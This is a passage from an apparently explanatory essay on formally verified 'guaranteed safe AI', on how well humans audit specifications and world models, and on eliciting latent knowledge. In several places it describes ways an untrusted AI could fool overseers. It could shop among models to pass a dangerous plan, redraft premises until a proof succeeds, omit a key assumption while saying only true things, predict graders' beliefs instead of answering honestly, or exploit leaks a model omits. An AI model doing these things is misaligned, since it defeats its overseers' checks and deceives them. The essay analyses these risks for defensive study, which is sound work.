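The developers of the seL4 kernel handle this problem by publishing their assumptions. In August 2026 Proofcraft, a company that works on the kernel's verification, completed a proof that seL4 on the AArch64 processor design prevents applications from learning information without authorisation (Proofcraft, 2026). The proof depends on the published assumptions. Long-standing assumptions include that the hardware works correctly, the kernel's small amount of hand-written assembly code is right, the kernel starts up in the correct state, and devices do not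 write to memory outside the kernel's control. The proof also doesn't cover information that leaks through timing, such as how long an operation takes. An engineer who wants to rely on seL4 can go through the list and ask whether each assumption holds for a particular machine.

### Where ready-made premises run out

All of these successes concern properties that people can state in a few lines, or that a standards body has already spelled out. Keles compares databases to a car's engine, which has a simple interface that mathematics can describe, and user interfaces to its seats, which have to suit the people who use them and can't be judged by a formula. Much of what people want from a safe AI is closer to the seats. A guarantee that an XML library won't crash is worthwhile, but an AI agent can cause great harm without crashing.

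A ready-made world model is even harder to obtain. Processors are an unusually favourable case because engineers build them to match a description, so a chip that departs from the official RISC-V specification is faulty. Fisheries, economies, ecosystems and human behaviour were not built to match a description, so any mismatch is an error in the model. People have built many models of them, but these models disagree, and none has the authority of a processor specification.

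The two-valve example falls in between. The plant's rules set the maximum water level, and the manufacturer's records can supply each valve's failure rate. But an engineer has to inspect the plant to find out whether these two valves share a compressed-air supply, because no standard, data sheet or test suite records that.

Where several human-written models exist, it might seem harmless to let the AI pick one. Suppose there are 20 published models of an economy, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a given dangerous proposal. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes it is

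1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An AI that can choose among the models therefore has a good chance of finding one that suits it, even though it wrote none of them. People have to choose the model before they see the proposal, just as the fuzz tests existed before Claude's proofs.

Developers could confine AI to tasks for which people can supply the premises. That would still allow much useful work on software, cryptography and some well-understood machinery. It would exclude most plans whose safety depends on how markets, ecosystems or people respond, unless human experts built and agreed on the models. Developers who want guarantees for those plans sooner will probably have an AI write at least some of the premises, which people will then have to check.

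## How well people audit formal specifications and models

When an AI writes some of a proof's premises, proponents of guaranteed safe AI rely on people to audit them. Specifications and explicit world models are easier to audit than neural networks because people can read them, but people can read a formal statement without noticing that it is wrong. In experiments, they have been fairly good at approving correct specifications and much worse at catching faulty ones.

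### Programmers judging AI-written assertions

An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition doesn't hold, so it can serve as a small postcondition. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions written by language models. The researchers chose 26 short functions and paired each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. Each programmer judged ten assertions while seeing the function and a plain-English description of it, and could assume that the function was correct.

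The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, about what they would have got by guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no lower when they were wrong. Experience with programming, Python or assertions did not predict who would do well.

The assertion that fooled the most people was for a function that takes two lists, a and b, and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. With shorter variable names, the faulty assertion was:

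`result == sorted(x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1)`

The right-hand side goes through a, keeps each element that also occurs in b and occurs exactly once in the result, and sorts them. Suppose a is 1, 1, 2 and b is 1, 4. The correct result is a single 1. But a contains 1 twice, so the right-hand side keeps it twice, and the assertion fails on the correct result.

Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the fault, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it. Each part of the faulty line seems to match a word in the description: "sorted" appears verbatim, "x in b" looks like "common", and "count(x) == 1" looks like "unique". The last match is wrong because the line counts elements in the result, which no longer has duplicates, instead of in a. The faulty assertion also holds for both worked examples in the description, since neither has a duplicate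 in its first list.

Kaufman and colleagues then had ten more programmers think aloud as they judged assertions. The programmers often compared an assertion with the description clause by clause. Most of those who worked through a counterexample did so to confirm an existing suspicion, and programmers don't suspect an assertion whose clauses all seem to match. In the main experiment, programmers averaged 123 seconds on the faulty assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted.

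An audit this unreliable only slightly lowers the share of assertions that are faulty. If 100 of 1,000 assertions were faulty, a reader with the measured approval rates would approve about 665 of the 900 correct ones and 51 of the faulty ones. About 7% of the approved assertions would then be faulty, compared with 10% before the audit.

Adding readers helps less than one might expect, because many readers can miss the same fault. If three readers each had an independent 51% chance of missing a fault, all three would miss it only 13% of the time. But 90% of readers missed the fault in the example above, and at that rate three readers would all miss it 73% of the time.

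Kaufman and colleagues counted an assertion as incorrect only if it rejected some correct result. In a safety specification, accepting bad results is more dangerous. They studied this defect by having programmers rate how fully each assertion captured the function's behaviour. For correct assertions, they compared these ratings with a measure of how many bugs each assertion could detect. They conclude that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness, but the correlation was 0.18, which suggests that the programmers had only a slight sense of which assertions were weak.

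### Judging whether a robot's specification is safe

Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about what must hold during a given stretch of time, such as "for the first 30 steps, the robot stays at least two squares from any opponent". Researchers have often called such rules interpretable. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors.

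They then ran their own test, showing 62 people a small grid set up for a game of capture the flag and a specification that limited how one team could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether the specification ruled out all plans or allowed a losing one.

The average score was 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and they were usually wrong about specifications that allowed a losing plan, the most important ones to catch in a safety audit. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

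Participants preferred English translations of the formulas but did no better with them, so difficulty with the symbols can't fully explain their errors. The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were highly confident, and no less confident when they were wrong.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to make people consider more than one plan. Their experiment was similar, with 55 participants and only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. One group had to draw three winning paths before calling a specification valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. A second group did the same with software that rejected any path that broke the specification. A control group answered without having to draw paths.

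The control group scored 62%, the group that drew paths 66%, and the group that also had the software 67%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Drawing paths took people about twice as long.

Three winning paths are weak evidence that every path wins, and finding them may have reassured people. When a specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely than the others to have drawn paths that obeyed it. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and checking whether the specification would stop it from getting caught. A verifier similarly searches for the worst behaviour a model allows.

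### Common misreadings of temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is an older, simpler notation that many verification tools use. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, mainly "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well several groups of students and 29 researchers who had used the logic before understood it. The idea for the study came from a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic and nobody in the audience caught it. When translating formulas into English, researchers got 15% wrong and students got 23% to 24% wrong. Error rates were higher for translating English into formulas, at 28% for researchers and 47% for students.

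One frequent mistake was to read an "always" into a formula that didn't contain it. Take a rule for the tank:

high → next(closed)

Unless it begins with "always", a rule that the valve must close when the level is high applies only at the first moment of the run. If the level is normal then and rises an hour later, the rule allows the valve to stay open. An auditor who mentally supplied the missing word would approve a specification that gives almost no protection.

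People also misread "until". In this logic, "the alarm sounds until an operator answers" is true only if an operator eventually answers. About half of the students in one group treated formulas of this kind as true even if the second event never happens. A line like this in a world model would rule out the case where nobody answers the alarm, and an auditor with the same misconception wouldn't notice.

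Specialists make these mistakes too. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues gave a similar test to people at a research symposium on temporal logic and AI. About 20% of the participants' descriptions of formulas were wrong, as were 34% of the formulas they wrote. The test was harder than the earlier one because it also covered a variant of the logic for sequences that end, and not everyone there specialised in that variant.

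Siu and colleagues also describe older experiments by Rick Vinter with computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. These experts sometimes replaced logical reasoning with habits from everyday language, including when a formula mentioned things in the real world, as nearly every formula in a world model does.

### From short formulas to whole models

These experiments don't rule out effective audits. Participants typically spent a couple of minutes on each item, worked alone and had little at stake, and few could run anything to test their answers. An engineer responsible for a chemical plant could spend weeks on its specification, try it on known histories of the tank and argue about it with colleagues. Siu and colleagues point out that courses in formal methods rarely give people practice in checking specifications by hand. They suggest that the field might learn from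 auditors and lawyers, whose training involves looking for broken rules.

In other respects the experiments were easier than a real audit. Participants knew exactly what the function or the robot was supposed to do, whereas people often disagree about what a safe outcome is. The specifications were also tiny. The longest one Hurley and colleagues used had 97 symbols, while the premises of the Signal proofs by Chaudhuri and colleagues run to about 26,000 lines.

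False alarms become a serious problem at that size. Suppose a model contains 1,000 statements, one of them faulty, and a reader judges each as accurately as the programmers Kaufman and colleagues tested. The reader would question about 260 sound statements, all of which someone would then have to investigate, and would have roughly an even chance of questioning the faulty one.

None of these experiments had experts audit a whole world model, and none involved assumptions about probability. They mostly measured whether people understand what a formula allows, but an auditor of a world model must also know whether the formula is true. For example, an engineer can understand the claim that valve failures are independent without knowing whether it is true.

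### Judging examples instead of formulas

The best-supported way to help auditors is to spare them some of the reading. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK that does this. It works as follows:

1. The user describes a requirement in English, and an AI writes several formal versions of it.
2. Conventional software finds concrete examples that some versions accept and others reject.
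3. The user accepts or rejects each example, or marks it "unsure".
4. The tool eliminates any version that has disagreed with the user twice, and continues until one version with enough support remains or none do.

If no versions remain, either the AI never wrote a correct one or the user answered inconsistently, which is useful to know before anyone relies on the specification.

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on regular expressions, which are formulas that describe patterns in text. A comparison group read four candidate expressions and either chose one or said that none was right. Each condition had 50 participants, and the table shows the share who reached the right answer.

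| Pattern | Read the expressions and chose | PICK, expressions visible | PICK, expressions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b, with b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Valid 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Valid calendar dates, with no correct candidate | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Valid variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

The gains were large for the words and the dates. For the times, only the version with hidden expressions did significantly better than plain reading, and for the variable names neither version did. The result for dates may slightly overstate the tool's benefit, because the correct outcome was to eliminate every candidate, which a user who rejects too much would also do. Of the people who only read the expressions, 13 said they used regular expressions regularly, and none of those 13 got both the words and the dates right.

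PICK also improved accuracy on access-control policies, which state who may do what in a computer system. It let novices do about as well with linear temporal logic as people trained in it.

The approach resembles TiCoder, which has users check the outputs of candidate programs, and it could work for a tank. Software could show an engineer a history in which the compressor stops and both valves fail together, and ask whether this could happen. An engineer who knew about the shared air supply would say yes, which would count against every model that excluded the history. But the software can find such a history only if at least one candidate model allows it. If one AI wrote all the candidates, they may well all assume that the failures are independent, and the engineer would never see the history.

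PICK also requires a formal language in which software can compute where two candidates differ. The examples must be small enough for a person to judge, such as a short sequence of valve positions rather than ten years of economic activity.

### ARIA's plans and other aids

Ammann's 2026 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme describes tools meant to let a small human team audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents. The tools would show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, direct their attention to where it is most needed, let them move between text and diagrams, and record where particular choices and changes came from. These are plans, and there is little evidence yet about how much most of them would help.

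Showing auditors edge cases looks promising. Hurley and colleagues suggest finding these with signal temporal logic, which can measure how narrowly a behaviour satisfies a formula. If a specification says that the water in a tank must stay below 3 metres, a history that peaks at 2.99 metres satisfies it by a centimetre. A tool could collect histories that only just pass and show them to the auditor. If somebody had written 20 metres by mistake, the tool would produce a history that peaked at 19.99 metres, and anyone who knew the tank was 3 metres deep would spot the error. Such histories would be less useful for finding missing requirements. Hurley and colleagues did not test the idea.

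A list of assumptions is most useful if it shows which ones the proof depends on. Software could find these by removing each assumption in turn and rerunning the verifier, without relying on the AI's opinion of which ones are important. In the two-valve example, the proof would fail without the independence assumption, so that assumption would go to the top of the auditor's list. The auditor could then examine the compressed-air supply instead of hundreds of harmless definitions. This method works only for assumptions that are stated separately in the model.

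The evidence on diagrams is discouraging so far. Siu and colleagues presented some of their specifications as decision trees, and people judged these no more accurately than the raw formulas. Some participants found the trees the easiest format and others the hardest. ARIA's diagrams would show how the parts of a system fit together. That may be a better use for diagrams, but it would also need testing.

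A record of changes could expose an AI that redrafts its premises until a proof succeeds. The underlying database, as Ammann plans it, would keep abandoned branches and dead ends as well as the successful path. An auditor of the two-valve model might then see that the first 14 drafts allowed for common causes of failure, that the verifier found no proof for any of them, and that the fifteenth was the first to assume the valves fail independently. This works only if the AI does all its drafting inside a system that it cannot edit or bypass.

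### When the AI explains its own work

Most auditors faced with 26,000 lines of premises would probably ask an AI to explain them. Kaufman and colleagues tested a small version of this by attaching AI-written comments to many of their assertions. Some comments described the assertion exactly, while others left something out, added something, or both.

Even the exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy, although people took longer when they had one to read. Comments that left out part of the assertion, but said nothing false about it, made programmers less accurate. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% when there was no comment, and were significantly less accurate than with exact comments. They were also more confident than people who had no comment, at 4.25 compared with 3.99.

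*Viverra* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) got better results by verifying the explanations. In this system, a language model writes a C program and claims about what the program does. A model checker tests each claim, and the system shows the user only those that pass, translated into English. In a small trial with online workers, seeing these claims improved accuracy on eight of ten multiple-choice questions and made no difference on the other two. On one question about the order of a program's output, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%.

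However, the researchers had built each question around one of the verified claims, so the comments nearly contained the answers. The trial shows that people can learn a fact from a comment, but it didn't test whether they would notice that an important fact was missing. Wu and colleagues warn that a partial list of verified facts may lead users to think the whole program is correct. The model checker also works on a simplified version of the program, so a claim that passes can still be false of the original.

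Asking people for their impressions can't replace a test with known faults. *SpecSyn* (2026) reports that 17 graduate students rated its AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions, both for helping them understand the code and for capturing its intended behavior. Participants in the other experiments also felt confident, including when they were wrong.

If an untrusted AI explains its own premises, the auditor is again taking the AI's word. The AI could mislead the auditor without lying, for example by accurately saying that each valve in the two-valve model fails once in a thousand demands, in line with the manufacturer's records, but omitting the assumption that the valves fail independently. Checking each sentence would not reveal the omission, because every sentence would be true.

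Auditors can avoid some of this by controlling where explanations come from. Claimcheck's translator, for example, is not shown the requirement its description will be compared with. A rival AI could also look for what the first one left out. PICK's examples are safer still in one respect, because conventional software computes them from the formulas and the AI cannot describe them misleadingly. But the AI still writes the candidates, so it influences which examples the auditor sees.

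## Is checking a model easier than checking the AI's judgment?

People often miss faults in formal statements, so a plant's operators might prefer to skip the world model and judge the AI's plans themselves. They can't formally verify the AI itself, because even a very small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than formal verification tools can usefully handle, as Hatfield-Dodds points out in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. They would therefore have to review the AI's proposals one decision at a time.

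### One audit or many reviews

Suppose that auditing the model costs A and reviewing one decision costs c. After n decisions, the audit is cheaper if A < n × c, which means

n > A / c

The Signal proofs rest on 26,000 lines of premises, which would take 260 hours to read at 100 lines an hour. If the premises for a tank were equally long, and an engineer needed half an hour to review each filling schedule, reading the premises would take as long as reviewing 520 schedules. A single tank with one schedule a day would reach that number in about 17 months, but 50 tanks that share a model would reach it in less than 11 days. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that spreading the work of an audit over many uses also gives developers less reason to evade safety measures.

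Running the verifier and reading its result also takes time. If it takes m per decision, the break-even point rises to A / (c − m), which is 650 schedules when m is six minutes.

The model also has to stay valid for that long. If the plant changes once a year and every change requires a full new audit, the operators spend 260 hours a year on audits to save about 180 hours of reviews, so the model never saves them time overall. If each change affects only a tenth of the model, and they can tell which tenth, the total hours saved exceed the total hours spent on audits during the second year.

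The two methods also fail in different ways. Suppose the AI will propose 20 dangerous schedules, and a reviewer has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Now suppose that all 20 look safe because of a single fault in the model, which an auditor has a 10% chance of missing. The chance that any get through is then only 10%, but if the auditor misses the fault, all 20 do. Both methods let through two dangerous schedules on average. If a single accident would be a catastrophe, the audit is much better. Real auditors may miss far more than 10% of faults, as the experiments with programmers suggest, and the audit's advantage shrinks as that figure rises.

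### Whole domains and single cases

People can check a written model in more ways than they can check an AI's verdict. The model's text stays the same, whereas an AI may give different answers to the same question. The operators can have one engineer check the part of the model that covers the valves and another the part that covers the air supply, see what the model predicts if the compressor stops, and run it on past incidents.

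These advantages have drawbacks. An AI that can submit many proposals can discover which unsafe ones a fixed model fails to reject. Dividing the work can also leave nobody to check an assumption that connects two parts, such as the independence of the valves.

A single case takes far less description than a model that covers every case. An engineer reviewing tonight's schedule can call the plant and learn that the compressor is running and that someone is standing next to the manual valve. The model has to be right about every night the plant might operate. If the plant has 40 components, each either working or broken, there are about a trillion combinations, and tonight's schedule involves only one.

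The gap is much wider in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that DNA synthesis machines should make only what has been proven safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds estimates in the talk that such proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and says that about 40% of the RNA in people is unknown. A biologist who reviews one order can ask much narrower questions, such as who placed it and whether the sequence resembles a known toxin. The answers can be enough to refuse the order, though they don't prove anything about safety in general.

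Hatfield-Dodds's software-testing library, Hypothesis, similarly lets programmers test a program without writing a full specification of it. They state a property that should always hold, and the library searches for inputs that break it.

Engineers can also shrink the model until it covers little more than a single case. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which an advanced AI controls the system while a simpler, more conservative controller stands by. The verifier only has to prove that, after the next couple of steps, the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety, rather than that the AI will always keep it safe. For the tank, the model would need to cover the next few minutes instead of the next year. This works if the backup controller can restore safety in time, which it can't do if it relies on the same two valves.

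### The exchange between Greenblatt and Skalse

Ryan Greenblatt, the sceptic, and Joar Skalse, the defender and one of the 2024 paper's authors, disagreed about cautious models in the online discussion of the paper. They disagreed mainly about how much a world model has to contain.

Greenblatt thought that even vast amounts of AI labour would very likely fail to produce a readable model that predicts the world as well as the AI does. Greenblatt used the example of code with unknown security holes to argue that such a model would have to be nearly as intelligent as the AI. Greenblatt also thought, with less confidence, that proofs about such a model would be unworkable. If a detailed simulation takes too much computation to run on many inputs, proving something about all inputs will hardly be easier.

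Skalse wanted the model to predict only the variables in the safety specification, and only for outputs the AI might produce. Greenblatt thought those variables could depend on almost anything, and compared the proposal to asking for a program that predicts the next word of scientific papers but only in lower case, which sounds like a smaller task but is just as hard.

When Skalse pointed to bridges and cryptographic protocols, Greenblatt asked for a case that existing tools can't check but a new world model could. Greenblatt doubted that a perfectly readable world model as capable as GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, would be useful for checking an AI's outputs, and concluded that a useful model would have to be smarter or have a very different set of abilities. Skalse agreed that such a model would be little use for safety proofs, but for a different reason. GPT-3's abilities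 are wide and shallow, and a safety proof usually needs narrow and deep ones. Skalse gave the example of a detailed model of the human body that could determine whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. People could use it to check an AI that designs drugs, even if that AI knew many things the model left out.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a table-tennis robot built by Google DeepMind that gives Skalse's view some practical support. The robot trained entirely in simulation, where the soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to model. Simulating the rubber with three extra springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. However, nobody has proved a limit on the error that the springs introduce, and a safety proof would need one.

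### Simple rules and difficult choices

Skalse also argued that the rules of a domain can be much simpler than good decisions within it. Learning the rules of chess is far easier than learning to play well. Suppose we want to be sure that nobody can beat a chess AI in n moves or fewer. Human testers could look for ways to win and train the AI against the ones they find, but they may overlook some. Alternatively, a network could learn the rules, people could estimate statistically how often the network gets the rules wrong, and a verifier could prove that nobody can win that quickly under the learned rules. If a real game contradicted those rules, the operators could shut the AI down.

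Computer scientists have proved versions of this claim for artificial environments. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes a game played on a row of zeros and ones. Each move flips two of the digits, and the player wins by reaching all zeros. The player can win from 0110 in one move but can never win from 0111, because flipping two digits never changes whether the number of ones is odd or even. A very shallow circuit can compute the effect of any move, but no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can determine which positions are winnable, because that depends on every digit.

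An ordinary program can solve this game by counting the ones, so the example shows a gap only for one restricted kind of computation. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs environments with a wider gap. The environments' rules are just as simple, but choosing the best action is NP-complete, which means no fast general solution is known. Zhu and colleagues also trained networks on simulated robots, and the networks consistently learned the rules of movement with less error than the long-run value of each action.

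Verification is still difficult, because the verifier has to work out what the rules imply. If an opponent has about 30 legal moves in each position, proving by brute force that a fixed chess program survives five opponent moves means checking 30⁵, or about 24 million, sequences from a single starting position. For 20 moves, the number has 30 digits. The approach is still worthwhile for anyone with a sound checker and an AI that is good at finding proofs, because the untrusted AI does the hard part and people only have to get the rules right.

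In some domains, the choices are easier to check than the rules. An engineer can see that shutting off the feed line to a tank is usually safe, but a model of the whole plant might take years of work.

### Hidden vulnerabilities and toxic drugs

Greenblatt's example looks different now that AI can write long proofs about real software. A model of a processor doesn't identify security holes, but it doesn't have to if whoever supplies a program must prove that no input leads to a memory error. The operators can then refuse only programs without proofs, instead of forbidding all code. In Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, the description of the processor was far simpler than Claude. Greenblatt had accepted that such checks help where possible. Direct judgment is much less reliable here, because a human reviewer would have to spot a flaw that the AI may have designed to be overlooked.

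But memory errors are only one kind of vulnerability. A program can handle memory correctly and still give full control to anyone who types a certain phrase. To rule that out, the specification has to state who may do what. A program can also leak a password through the time it takes to respond. Even the proofs about seL4 don't cover leaks of this kind. If the AI knows about a kind of leak that the world model leaves out, it can write code that passes the proof and leaks anyway.

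The drug example supports Skalse less than it seems to. The specification has only one variable, whether swallowing the chemical causes harm, and the model can leave out manufacturing and sales. But a chemical's effect depends on the patient's liver, gut bacteria, genes and whatever else they are taking, which is Greenblatt's point about variables that depend on almost everything. A cautious model that allowed for every unknown interaction would reject nearly all new drugs.

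Drug regulators assess drugs without a model of the whole body. They require tests on cells, animals and volunteers, and they sometimes approve a drug even though nobody fully understands how it works. These tests are slow and expensive, and they can miss rare side effects.

Skalse is right that a model can leave out most of what the AI knows, but it must include every way the AI could find to cause harm through its output. Few of these involve a processor's memory, while a great many involve the human body.

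### Eliciting latent knowledge

If an AI reliably told people what it knew, they could easily judge its decisions by asking it whether a plan was safe, without needing a world model. Getting an AI to reliably report what it knows is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, and Greenblatt thought the framework's plans for world models contained the same problem in another form.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with a story about a vault. An AI operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. A network called the predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show, and the AI chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor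 must somehow represent the tampering.

One remedy is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal computation. People can grade its answers only where they know the truth, for instance when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. A reporter that states what the predictor's computation implies about the diamond would answer all of these questions correctly, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The second reporter gives the wrong answer whenever the tampering is good enough to fool people.

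Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this worry into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an AI honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. Suppose the graders make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not favor any of the AIs that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that predicts the graders' verdicts instead of an honest one. If the graders also make mistakes during training, in a pattern that an AI can learn, every AI that performs as well as possible is dishonest.

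One of their examples is an AI that labels code as correct or incorrect. Even if engineers train it on code they understand and every label is right, that doesn't determine what it will do with flaws too subtle for them to see. It might report the flaws, or it might label the code correct because it predicts that the engineers would find none.

The theorem shows only that training on behaviour alone can't make honesty certain, a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. It gives no probability of failure and doesn't rule out methods that examine an AI's internal computation. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, which reads a concealed answer from a model's internal activity and distinguishes hiding an answer from not having one. The method works on models whose developers haven't trained them to evade it, but nobody can safely assume this about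 an untrusted AI. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model under graders of varying quality, then asks for the answer that an ideal grader would approve.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor that has no stake in the effects of its answers. Its training data records what most sources say as claims, such as "an engineer wrote that the valves fail independently", and reserves plain statements of fact for things like measurements, proofs and hypotheses. Asking how probable it is that the valves fail independently is then a question about the valves rather than about what engineers tend to write. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the training process and how rare dangerous predictors are, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes harm despite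 a safety filter on its answers. They give requirements for labelling the data but no finished method. Their guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data. For example, an honest predictor could overlook the shared air supply too if no record mentions it.

Skalse thought world models could avoid the problem. Developers could train a network to predict the safety variables directly, or people and language models could write a model in which each variable has a name. Greenblatt objected that the first option depends on how the network behaves beyond its training examples, since anyone can train a network to recognise a diamond in the cases that people can label. Skalse would use such a network only in situations similar to its training data. Greenblatt would accept the second option as a solution if the model were readable and exposed all the important variables.

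But the problem returns when an untrusted AI writes the readable model, because auditors can read every variable without learning what the AI knew and left out. If the AI had read the plant's maintenance records and knew about the shared air supply, nothing in the two-valve model would show that it knew.

### Verifying a learned model with less data

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, studied a version of the question that has exact answers. An untrusted *prover* has learned a rule h that answers yes or no for any input, such as whether a valve will fail at a given temperature. A *verifier* wants to know whether h is nearly as good as the best rule in some class H. Both can draw random examples with correct answers from the same source, and they can exchange messages. Let L(h) be the share of cases that h gets wrong and L(H)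 the lowest error rate of any rule in H. With high probability, an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier to accept a rule with

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

and no dishonest prover, however powerful, may get a worse rule accepted. The interesting question is whether the verifier needs fewer examples than it would need to learn a rule by itself.

If H contains an almost perfect rule, verifying h can take far fewer examples than learning. The verifier tests h on its own examples, and the number it needs is proportional to 1/ε², however complicated H is. Learning takes at least d/ε examples, up to a constant factor, where d measures the richness of H (the largest number of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way). If ε is 1% and d is a million, verifying takes roughly 10,000 examples and learning takes at least roughly 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

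Checking is harder without an almost perfect rule. The verifier can easily find out that h is wrong 15% of the time, but not whether another rule in H would do much better, so the prover has to show that none would. Suppose every rule in H has the form "the valve fails above t degrees". The prover reports that 4% of all records show a failure below 20 degrees, and another 4% show a valve that worked above 30. If t is at least 20, the rule gets the first group wrong, and if t is lower, it gets the second group wrong. Every rule in H is therefore wrong at least 4% of the time, and the verifier needs only a few examples to check the two percentages.

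Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to rules made of d such thresholds. Their verifier needs roughly √d examples, while learning needs about d, but the verifier may accept a rule with up to twice the lowest error rate, plus ε. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, removed the factor of two for a similar class. They also proved that verifying any class requires at least about √d examples. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives bounds that include ε. Under these bounds, ignoring constant factors, verification for a million intervals and an ε of 1% takes between 10 million and 100 million examples, compared with about 10 billion for learning.

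Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class of models for which verifying takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. For another broad class, which includes decision trees, the verifier needs a simpler kind of data rather than less of it. Random examples are enough for the verifier, while the prover has to ask about inputs of its choice. The verifier sends the prover a list of questions, including some the verifier can already answer, so a prover that lies risks getting caught.

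A second prover can help much more. In *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025), two provers, at least one of them honest, compete to convince a verifier which of two opaque models is better. When the provers disagree about a total, such as the number of inputs on which the two models differ, one states the total for each half of the inputs, and the other picks a half whose total is false. They keep halving until a single input remains, which takes 30 rounds for a billion inputs, and the verifier looks up the answer for that input. Canetti and colleagues show that a verifier can choose almost as well as possible with one such lookup, but the provers need exponential time in the worst case. If the verifier can't choose which input to look up and must rely on random examples, it needs at least about 1/η of them to choose correctly to within η. For a difference of two in a million,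 the limit in the two-valve example, that is 500,000 examples.

These theorems support the idea that checking a fixed model can take much less work than producing one, but they concern average error on examples from a fixed source. A safety proof depends on the model's accuracy about rare events and about plans that the AI may choose because the model is wrong about them. Cryptographers have also shown that whoever trains a model can plant some kinds of flaw that no efficient test will detect.

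### When each approach works better

Skalse's side has the better case where people can list the ways harm could happen, or where a cautious model can cover the unknown ones without rejecting every useful plan. Processors meet this condition, and so do electrical grids for many purposes. There must also be enough decisions to justify the audit before the domain changes. A grid operator who makes hundreds of similar switching decisions a month will soon have enough.

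Greenblatt's objection is strongest where harm can come through almost any route, as in an economy or a human body, and where the AI understands those routes better than the model represents them. Reviewing individual decisions is then often better, especially for a one-time action such as closing a particular dam. The reviewers need to understand the plan or be able to test it safely on a small scale.

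An AI's plan to redesign a country's financial system could fail both conditions, because no model would cover the routes to harm and no reviewer could understand the plan. The people in charge could still insist on smaller, reversible steps that they can understand, but they would lose any benefits that only the full plan could bring.

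## Testing a world model against data

If a world model assumes that two valves fail independently, the operators can test that assumption on the valves. They learn most from observations that the AI did not choose, because the AI could pick records that agree with its model. They might hold back last year's records until the AI has finished the model, or replay the plant's logs through it step by step, as researchers have done with software. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) describes a live version, in which a model and the real system run side by side on the same inputs while software compares their outputs and timing. The operators can also run experiments on the assumptions that matter most to the proof, or try to cause an event that the model rules out.

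### What an observation can refute

In the pump model from earlier, a minute of pumping adds at most 5 degrees. If one minute adds 6, the model is not a sound overapproximation, even if thousands of other minutes stayed within the limit. Results within the limit only make it more credible, and how much more depends on the test. Ten minutes in a heatwave with the oldest bearing in the plant are stronger evidence than a thousand minutes on a mild day with a new bearing, because a false limit is much more likely to be exceeded in the heatwave test.

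Engineers call a model *conformant* if it allows what the real system does. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) distinguishes three versions of this requirement, which let different kinds of proof carry over from the model to the system.

| Version | What the model must allow | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every output the system can show at each moment, taken one moment at a time | Claims that a dangerous output never occurs |
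| Trace conformance | Every whole sequence of outputs | Also claims about order, such as "the level falls after the alarm" |
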